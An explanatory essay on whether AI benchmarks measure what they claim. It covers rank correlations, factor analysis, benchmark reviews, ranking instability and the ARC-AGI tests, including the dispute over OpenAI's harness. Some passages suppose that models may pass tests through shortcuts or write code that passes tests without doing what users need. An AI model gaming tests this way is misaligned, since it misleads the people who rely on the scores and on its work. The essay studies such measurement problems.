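Psychologists distinguish several kinds of evidence that a test measures what it should. *Face validity* means only that the test looks right, and *content validity* that its questions cover all the important parts of the construct. The other main kinds depend on comparing scores with other results:

- *Convergent validity*: scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same construct.
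- *Discriminant validity*: they correlate less with scores on tests of different constructs.
- *Predictive validity*: they forecast how well the test-taker will later do at something else, such as a job.

Here are some invented results for five models:

| Model | Reasoning test 1 | Reasoning test 2 | Spelling test | Office projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 74 | 88 | 31% |
| B | 80 | 78 | 61 | 44% |
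| C | 70 | 66 | 93 | 52% |
| D | 60 | 48 | 70 | 38% |
| E | 50 | 55 | 79 | 25% |

To compare two columns, rank the models in each and find the difference d between each model's two ranks. For n models, *Spearman's rank correlation* is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation ρ is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. On the two reasoning tests, model C keeps the same rank and every other model moves by one place. The squared rank differences therefore add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The spelling test correlates with the two reasoning tests at 0.1 and −0.1. The reasoning tests agree with each other and not with the spelling test, so they pass the first two checks. But each reasoning test correlates with completed projects at only 0.3, which is poor predictive validity.

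One possible reason is that the same shortcut, such as choosing the longest option in a multiple-choice question, works on both reasoning tests. In any case, five models are too few to judge by, because two unrelated rankings of five models would correlate at 0.8 or more about one time in 15.

Correlations don't reflect anything that affects every model equally. If leaked answers added ten points to every model's score on the first test, the correlations would stay the same, though those scores would be too high.

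### What benchmark designers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks presented at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts read the papers and recorded how each benchmark's designers had defined, sampled and justified what they measured.

| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
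| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

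The count of benchmarks with evidence of validity is rather generous, because it includes those whose designers only suggested that the tasks captured what users want. But a test can be valid even if nobody has written down why. Bean and colleagues judge that the GSM8K benchmark is generally valid as a test of school mathematics. They are less comfortable with its use as evidence of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

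A reasonable choice of questions can bias a score. Test designers often reuse exams written for people. In a competition that bans calculators, the question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

Two experts separately read 46 of the review's papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages are less certain than their decimal places imply. The review also left out benchmarks that companies had released without presenting them at these conferences.

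### Different labels, similar rankings

Few benchmark designers compare their test with others, but anyone with enough computing power can do so. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark by what its designers said it measured. Seventeen tested capabilities, labelled as reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarisation, and the other 39 concerned safety, with labels such as bias and refusal. The researchers dropped four benchmarks that no longer separated the best models from the middling ones, and four whose results depended too much on answer format. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated the correlation between the two rankings of models.

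Capability benchmarks with different labels often correlated as strongly as those with the same label, with summarisation the only exception. A model's rank on a reasoning test predicted its rank on a knowledge test about as well as it predicted its rank on another reasoning test.

Answers to individual questions showed a similar pattern. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues compared two ways of predicting which questions a model would get right. One used a single ability score for both benchmarks, and the other used a separate score for each. They hid a fifth of the results and measured how well each method ranked the hidden right answers above the hidden wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate scores improved the predictions by 0.016 when both benchmarks tested reasoning, and by 0.011 when one tested reasoning and the other tested knowledge.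 By this measure, the reasoning benchmarks differed slightly more from one another than from the knowledge benchmarks.

The method can detect a real difference between kinds of benchmark. Some benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others measure whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second, and using a separate score for each kind improved the predictions by 0.062.

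Sometimes the form of the test mattered more than its subject. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske recommended measuring each of several traits by each of several methods, to separate the trait's effect on scores from the method's. Desai and colleagues did something similar with their benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted a high correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared label did. Benchmarks in which a language model marked free-form answers agreed especially closely with one another. The gender and race versions of a single bias benchmark also agreed more with each other than with other benchmarks' tests of the same kind of bias.

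BBQ is a benchmark of social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Companies often publish this accuracy score as their only measure of a new model's bias, and they could improve it by making the model better at reasoning without changing its biases.

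None of this proves that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model. In a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, arithmetic scores correlate strongly with vocabulary scores because older children do better at both, even though arithmetic and vocabulary are different abilities. Models also vary enormously in size and age, which could produce correlations in the same way. Desai and colleagues found the same patterns when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, but they did not remove the effect of general ability, which they say future work could do.

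### Separating ability from size, date and error

Ryan Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, is about removing such effects. Social scientists usually look for abilities with *factor analysis*, a method for finding a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations in a table of scores. Suppose a single factor correlates at 0.9 with one test and 0.8 with another, and nothing else connects the tests. The tests should then correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Factor analysis works backwards from observed correlations to factors that would produce them.

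Kearns argues that when researchers apply this method to language models, the main factor is largely a stand-in for the model's size, measured by its number of weights. Computer scientists instead use size to predict scores, but their method ignores measurement error. It therefore treats the quirks of particular benchmarks, such as mislabelled answers, as part of a model's ability.

Kearns combines the two in a model where size helps to predict a set of abilities, and the abilities predict the scores, with some error left over. On results from a public leaderboard, this model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis after Kearns adjusted for the complexity of both. It was also better than the computer scientists' method at predicting scores on benchmarks that were not used to fit it.

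Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (August 2026) summarised the effect of model size in Kearns's data. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. When Kearns subtracted from each score what size alone would predict, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The tests therefore had something in common besides size. This could be a general ability, or some developers may prepare their models for tests more thoroughly than others.

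Kearns hopes that many imperfect benchmarks can together give a good estimate of an ability, because their separate errors should average out. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, explain why this may not work. The usual theory of human testing is

score = true ability + random error,

where the error averages zero. A tired pupil loses three marks today and guesses luckily next week, so an average over many tests approaches the truth. Models' errors are often systematic. A particular wording or format can shift a model's score in the same direction every time. If multiple choice adds eight points to a model's score, then an average over 20 multiple-choice benchmarks is still eight points too high.

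Jo and Wilson conclude that a score is always an inference that depends on a theory of ability, even if the evaluator never states one. Under some theories, questions that separate strong test-takers from weak ones count for more, so two models with the same number of right answers can get different ability estimates. Another theory includes a "guess" probability, the chance that a test-taker without the required skills still answers correctly, for instance through a shortcut.

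### When two checks disagree

Zhu tested whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything that academic tests do not. Zhu used data from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which tests all models in the same way. Twelve benchmarks had enough results, and four of them were "economic", meaning that they imitate professional work or multi-step tool use. Of 421 model configurations (some were the same model with different settings), 96 had scores on all twelve. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before analysing the data.

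The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. Zhu tested whether the economic benchmarks formed a separate factor and found that they did not. One factor was enough by the rule chosen in advance, and the models' release dates accounted for about half of the variation in it.

For the second check, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three separate factors. If the twelve tests measured only one thing, the average should predict the hidden scores as well as the factors do. The average explained 77.1% of the variation in those scores and the factors explained 80.8%, a small gain that is unlikely to be due to chance.

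So one check suggested a single ability and the other several. Zhu points out that the checks set different standards. A new factor has to explain more variation than expected from random data, and 96 configurations are a small sample for detecting one, whereas a small improvement in prediction is easier to detect.

The second result is also less secure than the first. It held for the methods that fitted the data best, which add up weighted scores, but reversed for methods based on decision trees. The factors also improved predictions of the eight academic benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the result does not show that paid work requires a special ability. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the eleven predictors. Hiding all four at once would have been a better test of whether academic scores are enough.

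Neither check compared scores with anything outside the leaderboard. In Zhu's analysis, "predictive" means that scores on some benchmarks predict scores on another. The economic benchmarks may predict how useful a model is to an accountant or a programmer, but finding out requires measuring that usefulness separately.

The strong correlations are evidence against the idea that each high score comes mainly from a shortcut that works on only one benchmark, because there would then be little reason to expect the scores to agree. But the correlations could also arise from a shortcut that works on many benchmarks, or from developers training for all the well-known tests at once.

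### Hardt on what rankings can do

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks have been useful mainly for ranking models. Quanta Magazine's interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), describes his view that they are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". In his article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he accepts most of the complaints against benchmarks, including that developers exploit quirks in the data and that scores give a distorted picture of ability. He still thinks benchmarks helped produce real progress, and wants to know why they did.

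His answer comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers competed over in the 2010s. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes the best-known check, in which researchers built a new test set in 2019 the same way as the original. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new pictures, but their order stayed almost the same. According to Hardt, researchers later trained that period's main models from scratch on ImageNot, a collection of noisy pictures from the web that resembled ImageNet only in size, and the ranking was the same again. A developer who used ImageNet to choose the better of two designs would usually have chosen well, even though the scores were unreliable.

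Hardt thinks language-model benchmarks deserve less trust than ImageNet. The ImageNet models were all trained on the same pictures, but nobody outside a company knows what its language model was trained on. A worse model can rank higher because it was trained on more material like the test. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who crammed outscoring a better one who didn't. He proposes giving every model the same extra training for the task before testing it.

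There is some evidence that model rankings agree better across tests when all the models practise first. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The two rankings differed at first but agreed much better after this practice. The paper's method needs no separate training data, which makes it easier to apply to new benchmarks.

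Equal practice makes a ranking fairer, but it doesn't remove shortcuts, since all the models may learn the same ones while practising. It also means the ranking measures performance after extra training, while a buyer who will use a model exactly as sold may care more about how it does without that training.

Hardt also worries about benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, because the order of the best models can depend on which weak models are in the comparison. Suppose model X beats model Y on two tasks and Y beats X on a third. X has the better average rank, (1 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1.33 against Y's 1.67. If we add two models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between Y and X on the third, X drops to fourth on that task. Its average rank becomes (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2, while Y's is still 1.67, so Y now ranks first although neither X nor Y has changed. Averaging the scores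 themselves avoids this problem, but then somebody has to decide how many points on one task are worth a point on another.

Two recent studies suggest that rankings of language models can be quite unstable. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one underlying dimension accounted for 95% of the variation in scores on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Yet two benchmarks that both ask models to rate the severity of software flaws ranked the same ten models differently. Their rank agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.29, where 1 is perfect. For two of the ten models picked at random, the benchmarks would put them in the same order about 65% of the time. The benchmarks used incompatible rules for extracting and scoring the answers, which may explain much of the disagreement.

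*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares how models rank on tests of common sense with how they rank on tasks people might choose a model for. A model's rank typically differed by six or seven places between the two, and the top three models were seldom the same. The models date from 2022 to 2024 and include some very small ones, so current models may behave differently.

Koyejo, who also worked on the study of 53 models, distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass and as a certificate. A developer using it as a compass needs to know only whether a change helped, and wastes some time if the benchmark is wrong. A regulator using it as a certificate is deciding whether a system is safe to release, and a mistake harms other people. The regulator needs a score that shows how safe the system is, because even a perfectly reliable ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good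 enough.

### Strange intelligence

When people with high scores on a test also do well at other things, the test has predictive validity for people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that nobody can assume the same for machines. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI combines abilities in a pattern people are not used to. A system may be far better than any person at one task and fail at another that a child could do.

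Like Legg and Hutter, they doubt that human IQ tests work for machines. They say that solving the puzzles correlates, at best, with a wider set of abilities only in humans. Language models can already score above the human average on such tests, but it doesn't follow that the models have the other abilities of a person with that score.

Their argument applies equally to failures. Some image-recognition systems make ridiculous mistakes, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, and critics have taken these as proof that the systems understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and that these mistakes would look just as ridiculous to a creature that didn't make them. One silly error reveals a blind spot but not how capable the system is elsewhere.

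Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim that general intelligence cannot be reduced to a single number without making arbitrary choices, because there are so many goals and environments and no correct way to weight them. They think different abilities correlate only weakly, relying partly on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people have several separate kinds of intelligence. But psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. The leaderboard data seem to count against their view too, since scores that correlate at 0.79 are easy to summarise in one number.

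Both can be right, because a correlation among models doesn't show how models compare with people. Suppose the percentage of a job's tasks that a person can do is always their examination score minus 5, while for a model it is the score minus 50. The correlation is perfect in both groups, and the examination ranks models correctly. But an employer who knows only the pattern for people will expect a model that scored 90 to do 85% of the tasks, when it can do only 40%. To learn what a model's score means, somebody has to measure how models do at the job.

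The leaderboard also covers only part of what people can do. Zhu left the leaderboard's only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had been tested on it, so all the high correlations are between tests without images. Most of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* were to visual questions, and a wider set of tests might make models look stranger.

### Products that anyone can check

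People can check some work directly, without inferring anything from a test. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settled two other central conjectures in the same area of mathematics. By the next day, the proof was also in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI published both versions later that month with its article *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

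A mathematician who wants to use the theorem doesn't need to know whether the models reasoned much as people do, used heuristics or tried an enormous number of dead ends. A proof typed at random would be just as good if it passed the checker. Block's objection to his lookup-table machine is irrelevant here, because the mathematician is judging the proof and not the machine.

Someone who wants to infer a general ability from the proof still has to ask how the models produced it. The evidence is unusually good in one respect, because it rules out the most common worry about benchmarks, that the models remembered or looked up the answer. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so a system that could only retrieve known solutions had practically no chance of passing.

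One success does not establish a success rate. A system that solves one open problem out of two attempted is very different from one that solves one out of 500, though both may produce the same proof. Success can also depend on having a checker that picks out correct proofs. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a system that makes 3,000 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%, and the checker will find the correct proof. If the same system writes 3,000 business plans and only about three are any good, the owner of the business is not much better off without a reliable way to identify them.

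The same system can be extremely useful for mathematics and nearly useless for planning, even if its attempts are equally good at both, when only the mathematics can be checked. A proof shows only what the system can achieve with a checker. Knowing how it found the proof would help to predict how it would do without one. A system that found the proof through a short chain of sound steps is more promising for other work than one that needed thousands of attempts.

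### More code, not many more programs

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think that people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will determine how soon AI has its effects.

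Software is a good example of the difference because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests but not whether anybody needs it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not keep pace with either increase.

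Shortcuts could explain part of this. If models write code that passes the tests but doesn't do what people need, programmers have to repair it or throw it away, and the extra activity produces few releases. But the figures alone can't rule out several other explanations.

The simplest explanation is that writing code is only one part of releasing software. People also decide what to build, review changes, talk to customers and get approval. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work on a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase). The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8, or about 0.77 of the original. The same team can then make 1 / 0.77, or about 1.3 times as many releases. That is a 30% increase, even if the new code is perfect. The 36% is invented to fit, but it is not an unreasonable share.

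Coding activity may also be a poor measure of work. Programmers who use AI may save smaller changes more often, try ideas they would have skipped, or write tools only for their own use. Some of this is valuable but doesn't increase the number of releases. Downloads depend on how much software people want, and people don't have 30% more time to use it.

The wider gap between checkable and open-ended tasks has other possible causes. Developers can train models on millions of problems that a computer can mark, so models may be better at those problems without using any shortcut. Success on open-ended tasks is also harder to measure. If two editors disagree about which of two essays is better, at least one of their judgements is a bad guide to quality, and noisy judgements make any test look less predictive than it is.

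Random error in two measures lowers the correlation between them. Psychologists estimate the highest correlation one can expect as the square root of the product of the measures' *reliabilities*, where reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. If a benchmark has a reliability of 0.9 and human judgements of the work have 0.5, the highest expected correlation is √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.67, even if the benchmark measures exactly the right ability. A correlation of 0.6 would then be close to the maximum, but someone who expected 1 might wrongly conclude that the benchmark measures the wrong ability.

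To find out how much of the software gap comes from shortcuts, researchers could track what happens to the extra code. If reviewers reject more of it, or users report more faults, the models are probably passing tests without solving the problem. If good code waits for weeks because nobody has time to review it, a better model would mostly make the queue longer, and the company needs more reviewers.

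## The ARC-AGI tests from definition to near-perfect scores

François Chollet published the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. By late 2026 AI systems had near-perfect scores on the third version of the test. ARC is a good case for studying what happens when developers can aim at a definition of intelligence, because few such definitions have been put into practice as thoroughly.

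The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts that the winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force, with a program that tried combinations of operations until one fitted the examples. People had written those operations, so in Chollet's terms the program started with much of the solution. Entries of this kind dominated for three years. In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which now maintains the test and runs a yearly contest. An entry in that year's contest scored 53.5% using *test-time training*, which adjusts a network's weights on a puzzle's examples before the network answers.

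### o3 and the first version

In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 75.7% of 100 *semi-private* puzzles, and 87.5% when it could use far more computation. The semi-private puzzles are unpublished, but testers have to send them to a developer's servers to run the model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called the result a "step-function increase" in what AI could do. He did not think o3 was an AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he thought the next version of the test might cut its score to below 30%. He said we would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

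OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. That is a legitimate use of a training set, and people at OpenAI denied having made a special version for the test. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the training had raised the score.

### ARC-AGI-2 and overfitting by reasoning models

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning, and people took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, and the average person scored 60%. The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored about 3% at medium effort, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, so Chollet's forecast was right by a wide margin.

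At high effort, o3 answered only 15 of the 120 puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* warns against quoting accuracy figures from such runs, because the puzzles a model finishes are probably the easier ones. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, answered only 29 of 100 puzzles on the first version at high effort, and got 89% of those right.

The 2025 contest attracted 1,455 teams. ARC Prize reports that the best entry scored 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle, so nobody won the grand prize, which required 85%. A year later, four teams passed 85%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the score came from the hidden part of the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz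 quoted that month.

ARC Prize does not put all of this progress down to better reasoning. In its review of 2025 it described a problem it called knowledge-dependent overfitting, and the technical report on ARC-AGI-3 explains how this can happen even if no private puzzle ever leaks:

1. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers.
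3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. The developer repeats this, perhaps for millions of puzzles.

If the private puzzles are similar enough to the public ones, almost every private puzzle will closely resemble one of those millions, so the model will have little left to work out during the test.

ARC Prize believes that leading models had this advantage, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3. The prompt contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model wrote about green for 3 and magenta for 6, the colours that ARC assigns to those digits. This is good evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data, but it does not show how many points this added to its score. Another model, GPT-5.2, lost up to 14 points on the original puzzles when researchers replaced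 the digits with symbols, which gives a rough idea of the size of its advantage.

A high score on ARC-AGI-2 is also weak evidence of which kind of system earned it. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that contains no neural network. It uses hand-written pattern-matchers to guide a search for short programs that fit the examples, and takes about 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. Its score put it on a par with the top three teams of 2025 on the private puzzles.

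### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. They contain no words, numbers or familiar conventions such as green for "go".

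The designers had to keep the games from being too similar. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This test is a practical version of how Chollet's formula uses program length.

Only 25 games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private, for the contest. The designers gave the private games different mechanics from the public ones so that training on millions of imitations of the public games would be less useful.

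Ten members of the public tried each candidate game in a test centre, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games by this standard, but no single person solved them all, and a typical visitor might well fail some. In March, the best AI model on the official leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

### How actions become a score

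The score depends on how many actions an AI needs compared with people. For each level, it is the human baseline divided by the AI's number of actions, capped at 1.15 and then squared. An AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 therefore gets (10/100)², or 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. ARC Prize squared the ratio because it considered half marks too generous for a player who needed twice as many actions as a person.

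Later levels count for more. Here are invented results for a game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 16 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | not finished | 0 |

The game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1.3225 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.64 + 5 × 0) / 15, or about 46%. A separate rule caps the score at the weighted share of levels finished, here 10/15, or 67%. The final result is the average over all games.

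The technical report is inconsistent about the cap. Its text limits a level's score to 115%, but its formula applies the cap before squaring, so level 2 earns 132%. The difference is small, since the game in the example would score 44% with a limit of 115%.

The baseline matters more, and it has changed. At launch it was the number of actions taken by the second-fastest human player on each level. By the report's April version it was the *upper median*, which is the middle action count among people who finished the level, or the higher of the middle two. Suppose four people finished in 8, 10, 15 and 20 actions. The old baseline is 10 and the new one is 15, so an AI that takes 15 actions would score 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, describes the baseline as the median among players who completed the level, which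 agrees with the April version.

People who gave up don't count towards this median, so on the last level of a hard game it may come from only two of the ten people who tried. momom2 complains in *momom2's Shortform* that the baseline is noisy, close to the best possible play in some games and far from it in others. A score of 100% is also well above what most people get. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

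To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished that slowly earns at most 4%. The effect on that level's score is small, but if the cutoff ends the game, a model that is slow to discover the rules on level 2 cannot use them on levels 3 to 5, which carry 12/15 of the weight.

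### Rules against preparing for the test

ARC Prize wanted its official leaderboard to show how well a model copes with games that nobody prepared it for, so it said it would discount, as far as possible, any gains from targeting the test directly. This covers training on imitation games and building a special *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can use. To show how little a high score on the public games can mean, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

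Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at only three games. In a variant of one public game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that engineered harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games. But neither of these two games was among the three the researchers had seen, so the example shows that the harness's benefit carried over to one unfamiliar game and not the other.

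The official leaderboard therefore gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. Each model's full reply, including any notes it wrote for later, carried over to its next turn. This seemingly neutral setup affected some models a great deal.

### The harness dispute

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. The same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about covering networks with loops, and had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's researchers found it odd that the model did so badly at simple puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the model's memory.

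The official harness kept the model's past moves and the brief notes written with them, but discarded its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 pictures, while a single late level can take a person 50 actions.

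OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between turns, and the other, called *compaction*, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much as before.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored. The comparison is unreliable because OpenAI's figure is for the public games, which ARC Prize never uses for official scores, and because the two models used different harnesses.

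Chollet replied that a harness must not contain knowledge of the benchmark, but that general settings available to every customer were acceptable. He admitted that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but thought this was tolerable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the semi-private games. It called OpenAI's arrangement the provider adapter.

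| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning made almost no difference to Astra's score when it used the adapter. Astra scored 34 points lower at maximum effort without the adapter than it did with the adapter and no reasoning. Runs with the adapter also cost less, at $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 without it.

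OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" the test. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), a draft for journalists gave the score as 98.6% and the published post gave 99.99%. ARC Prize's table suggests an innocent explanation, since 98.6% is the adapter score at maximum effort and 99.9% is the best of the six single runs. Choosing the best run inflates the score slightly, but this hardly matters this close to 100%.

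The choice of harness matters much more. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra had the adapter. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% without the adapter and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in a few months.

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, again with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. According to posts by Mowshowitz, it scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% when both models used the standard harness.

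### Which setup measures the ability

Chollet's definition is about learning efficiently from experience, which requires memory. The people in the test centre remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. A model in the standard harness is more like someone who forgets every plan after each move and has to rely on a notebook. If it fails, it may be bad at learning the game or at keeping the notebook, and the score does not show which.

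ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to manage under these conditions, and that every model gets the same interface. Fable 5.2's 79% shows that a model can score well with a good notebook. But the same interface may not be equally difficult for every model. OpenAI trains its models to have their earlier reasoning available, so removing it may lower their scores more than those of a rival trained differently.

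The adapter seems to be the better setup for testing intelligence as Chollet defines it. It contains nothing about the games, so it adds nothing to the system's prior knowledge. The harnesses that ARC Prize wanted to exclude do add prior knowledge, because they contain strategies that people worked out. The standard harness is still useful for tracking one company's models over time, and for buyers whose software will not keep the reasoning.

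Systems built for the contest are on the other side of Chollet's line. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that runs a freely available language model on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents test guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, and record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. The system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. A much larger commercial model with no such preparation scored about the same in the standard harness, so the score alone is weak evidence of how general a system is.

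Tools raise the same question. In a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code, Astra wrote a small library for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize credits such results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers didn't even have scratch paper.

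### What Astra's notes reveal

ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but none as precise as those Astra carried forward in the standard harness. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, that it is carrying nothing, and its direction. Others list which cell to click for each operation, or the order in which to lengthen and shorten the parts of a mechanism. ARC Prize concluded that Astra turns an unfamiliar game into a compact symbolic model, a short description of the objects and rules that it can use to plan.

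Astra's notes are better evidence about its process than a rule that a model states for a finished grid. Astra wrote them before its next moves, and once the harness had deleted its private reasoning, they were one of the few ways it could carry a plan into the next turn. If the notes had been wrong, or if Astra had not used them, its plans should have failed.

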